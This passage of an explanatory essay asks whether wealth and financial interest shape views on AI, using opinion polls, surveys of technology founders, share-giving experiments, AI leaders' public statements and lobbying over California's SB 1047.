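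Quinnipiac University found little difference by occupation, with 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expecting AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. Current AI can do far more of an accountant's work than a plumber's, so office workers should have been more worried if people judged the future mainly by the danger to their own jobs. Only 30 percent of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

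Differences by age fit the idea of protection from harm somewhat better. Retired people don't have to compete with AI for work, and 57 percent of the oldest generation expected fewer jobs, compared with 81 percent of the youngest adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, also found that people under 30 use AI more than their elders and expect more harm from it. But despite being safer from unemployment, only 20 percent of Quinnipiac's oldest generation were excited about AI, compared with 35 percent of the youngest.

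Class position also can't explain how fast opinion has changed. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent between April 2025 and March 2026. Few people's class position can have changed much in those eleven months, so news, experience or politics must have shifted opinion. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar change in a Bentley University and Gallup poll that asked a different question. Nearly four in ten adults thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

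### Poorer countries are often more hopeful

People in rich countries often aren't more optimistic about AI than people in poor ones, which is evidence against the idea that a comfortable life makes people optimistic about it. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. Stanford HAI reports that excitement was highest in China and Indonesia, while North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Forty percent of respondents worldwide thought AI would make their own jobs better, compared with 33 percent of Americans.

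Khosla could cite these results to support his claim that the poorer half of the world has the most to gain. A tutor on a phone is worth more to a child whose school has no science teacher than to one who already has a private tutor.

The samples may be misleading, however. In a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, more than 80 percent of respondents in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. But the survey was online, and its Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. If other international surveys have the same problem, some of the apparent optimism in poor countries comes from their better-off residents, as the class explanation would predict. Still, the differences between countries remained after the Melbourne researchers adjusted for age and education.

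Singapore is another reason not to explain everything by national wealth. It is one of the richest countries in the world, yet its people are among the most hopeful about AI. In Singapore, 81 percent of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 76 percent in Indonesia, which is much poorer, and 31 percent in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. People who expect their government to handle the harms can look forward to the benefits, whatever their income. Attitudes can still change in countries where hope is common. In India, the share of people who felt nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points in a year.

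### What technology founders believed before the AI boom

None of these polls covers enough founders or billionaires to show what they think as a group. The best survey of founders is in Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra's *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018). In February 2017 they contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies, and 691 responded. Most of the American respondents were millionaires.

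The founders mostly supported redistribution. Eighty-three percent supported higher taxes on people who make more than $1 million a year, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. Only 24 percent wanted the government to provide only defence and police, compared with 68 percent of Republican donors. But they resembled those donors on regulation. Eighty-two percent thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence.

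Financial interest can explain the second set of opinions but not the first, because many of these people would have had to pay the higher taxes themselves. Broockman and colleagues also ran an experiment, which two of them describe in Gelfand (2020), *The Rise of the ‘Liberaltarian’*. They asked some people whether Uber should be able to charge more when demand is high, and others whether florists should be able to charge more on Valentine's Day or Mother's Day. The public split about evenly on both questions. Nearly all the founders approved of both, although higher flower prices don't benefit the technology industry.

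The views also seem to come before the money. In 2018 the researchers surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Computer science students already shared many of the founders' opinions, but biology students did not. This is good evidence of selection, though a student who expects to found a company may already think like someone who owns one. Selection also doesn't produce a uniform workforce. *The high-tech elite?* (Be'ery and Epstein, 2025) found that European technology workers had a generally liberal outlook but were neither a homogeneous group nor entirely distinct from other people.

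The survey is nearly ten years old, has no questions about AI, and mostly covers people far less rich than Elon Musk, but its findings fit several of today's leaders well. Khosla wants to tax capital gains heavily and also warns against aggressive regulation. OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund and new taxes, while its president is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, which campaigned against the sponsor of a state AI safety law. Many founders held this combination of views before there was an AI boom to protect, so it may not be hypocrisy. Malhotra describes their approach as letting markets operate freely and redistributing the income afterwards. If the redistribution never comes, this approach leaves workers without unions or job protection.

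Of the 100 richest people in technology on a 2017 Forbes list, 30 had verified Twitter accounts in English. *A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) compared 49,790 of their tweets with the same number by ordinary American users. The billionaires used words related to merit in about 9 percent of their tweets, twice as often as the ordinary users, and wrote about the future more positively. The researchers conclude that the technology elite believes more strongly than the public in meritocracy, the idea that talent and effort should determine rewards.

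The word counts are weak support for the conclusion, though it may be right. The researchers' list of merit words includes "value", "plus", "advantage" and any word that begins with "great", so a chief executive who tweets about a great new product counts as praising merit. The billionaires also may not have written the tweets, since Inverse notes that the researchers themselves thought publicity staff might manage the accounts.

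Comparing them with other rich people is more useful. Seventeen of the 100 had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, and the researchers read their letters alongside those of other signatories. The technology billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but no more often than people who had made their fortunes elsewhere. Brockmann and colleagues think the billionaires sincerely believe in their causes and in democracy, but fail to see that spending so much money on politics undermines democracy. They therefore reject the view that such people are simply hypocrites. Such a person could sincerely want everyone to share the gains from AI while making it harder for voters to decide how those gains are shared.

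### What happens when people are given shares

People may buy AI shares because they are already optimistic about AI, so a survey of shareholders can't show whether owning shares changes anyone's mind. Researchers can test this with an experiment that assigns shares at random.

In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) ran an experiment with 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They gave some participants Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. A comparison group got nothing, and 25 percent of that group voted for parties that favoured peace talks. Among people given assets, that share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher, and support for parties sceptical of talks was 4 to 5 points lower.

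The effect was at least as strong among new investors who no longer held any assets on election day, and so no longer stood to profit from the rise in regional share prices that peace talks tend to bring. Trading seems to have made participants more aware of what conflict costs the economy, and the effect on how they intended to vote was still there a year later.

A second experiment is closer to the dispute about AI. In VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo describe a study of 2,700 adults in England, of whom 1,560 received £50 to invest over six weeks. The investors' views on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success moved to the right by about a tenth of the difference between Labour and Conservative voters. The views of people who traded with pretend money did not detectably change. Investment performance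 made little difference, and the investors did not turn against spending on the unemployed.

Together, the experiments show that owning shares can change people's sincere political views. Someone who follows share prices every day gets used to seeing events as good or bad for business. A founder whose fortune depends on AI presumably does this far more, so she may notice each new sign of AI's usefulness and overlook the graduates who can't find a first job. Her wealth would then affect her views without making her dishonest. But nobody knows how to extrapolate from £50 to $29 billion, and neither study involved AI. The effects were also modest. In Israel, about 95 of every 100 people voted for the same side as they would have without the assets.

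### Does predicting doom sell AI?

In late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and most of their heads dismissed or ignored the danger that AI could cause human extinction, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*. If talk of extinction helped the industry, its leaders should have been talking about it a lot. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely found that Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who explicitly said that AI could end humanity.

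Lovely also found that leaders who did warn became more optimistic as their companies grew. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think we would all go extinct and that he expected "the best world ever". Dario Amodei published his most hopeful essay in October 2024. Lovely suspects that pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators explains much of the change, though he acknowledges that they may have changed their minds as they learned more about AI.

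This is good evidence against a conspiracy by the largest companies, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon sells computing to cautious businesses and gains nothing by frightening them. A young company that needs billions from investors might benefit from the idea that its product could radically change the world. An employee at one of the leading AI companies told Lovely that the concern is usually genuine, which is some evidence of sincerity, although that person also had a stake in the answer.

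Events since 2024 fit neither the theory that wealth makes people hopeful nor the theory that Amodei gives warnings to raise money. He became much more worried in 2026, just as his shares became worth tens of billions of dollars. By then investors were eager to buy, so he had less reason to use warnings to raise money. The warnings didn't put these investors off, but that doesn't show that the warnings attracted them.

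### People of similar wealth disagree

Huang and Amodei have become extremely rich from the AI boom, but Huang calls Amodei's fears nonsense. Khosla and Andreessen run venture capital firms, but they disagree about whether most people will have jobs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award and each spent about a decade at large technology companies, but LeCun rejects nearly all of Hinton's fears. Wealth and occupation in the broad sense can't explain these disagreements, because they hardly differ within each pair.

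Business interests may well affect which policies Huang and Amodei support, but they are a worse explanation of what the two men predict. A defender of the class explanation could point out that Huang sells chips to every AI company, so a slowdown would reduce his sales whichever company is ahead. Amodei's company, Anthropic, already has a strong model, so compulsory testing might hurt a new competitor more. But Amodei could ask for compulsory testing without forecasting 10 to 20 percent unemployment, which mostly makes people angry at companies like his.

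Explanations based on financial interest are also too easy to fit to whatever a leader says. A critic can say Amodei is advertising his product's power when he warns about AI and protecting sales when he reassures people, so financial interest can't explain why he said one and not the other. Altman's 2015 remark is more informative because he made it before he had an AI company to promote. Musk's 2014 warnings are slightly less informative because he already owned part of one.

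### What people give up for their views

People can say anything, so it helps to look at what they have given up or risked. The largest promise is the Anthropic founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth. At the share price of early December 2026, each of them would give away about $23 billion and keep nearly $6 billion. If they keep the promise, it will be hard to argue that they built the company mainly to get rich. But they could still want influence, and they would keep their special voting share. The pledge is also weak evidence of what they expect from AI, because a founder might give the money away either because they expect abundance and don't need so much or because they fear extreme inequality.

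A resignation shows that someone felt strongly enough to leave, but its financial cost depends on what that person gave up and did next. Hinton left Google in 2023, but he was 75 and already famous. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, two months before its shares began trading. That decision was very expensive if it meant giving up shares, but much less so if Coxon had already earned them and could keep them. Amodei and his co-founders became far richer by leaving OpenAI than most people who stayed.

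Lobbying and political spending are better evidence of what companies want from governments, because they cost money and can change the law. In 2024 California considered Senate Bill 1047, which Lovely describes as the first real attempt to impose binding AI safety rules in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and it failed. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the statement on extinction the year before. Someone can fear extinction and still think a bill is badly written, but a company that opposes a bill without proposing a better one gives the public little reason to trust its warnings. Anthropic has at least drafted rules of its own, which would require testing of its models as well as its rivals'.

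The same test raises doubts about optimists who promise to share the gains. Andreessen, his allies and Leading the Future are known for spending on elections, but not for a similar effort to get Congress to tax capital or set up a public wealth fund. Founders favoured both lighter regulation and higher taxes in 2017, but the AI industry's political money has so far gone mostly towards lighter regulation.

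### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Suppose an electrician says your wiring is dangerous and offers to replace it for $5,000. He profits if you believe him, so you have a good reason to get a second opinion. But his profit doesn't affect whether the wiring is dangerous, and if he shows you a scorched cable, that is evidence regardless of what he earns. It would be a mistake, and possibly a fatal one, to conclude that the wiring is safe because he wants the job.

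Arguments about AI can also be judged separately from the interests of the people who make them. As Obsolete puts it, "conflicts alone aren't discrediting". Andreessen's argument that displaced workers will always find new jobs fails if machines can do the new jobs too, no matter who makes it. Hinton's claim that owners will keep the gains depends on taxes, ownership and competition, which anyone can study without knowing how he makes his living. Economists can check the assumptions of a model that an Anthropic adviser wrote.

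Motives matter more when the public can't check a claim. Outsiders usually can't test a company's claim that an unreleased model is safe, or that it can do the work of half the lawyers in a city, so the company's interest in being believed is a reason to discount the claim. It makes sense to give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interests, as when an employee publicly contradicts the chief executive.

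Motives can also affect which true things people mention. An investor can describe the children an AI doctor would save, and a critic can describe the workers who lose their pay, without either saying anything false. Listeners can correct for this by asking each about the other's evidence. For claims about what happens inside an AI company, listeners need someone who can check firsthand, which is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators work there.
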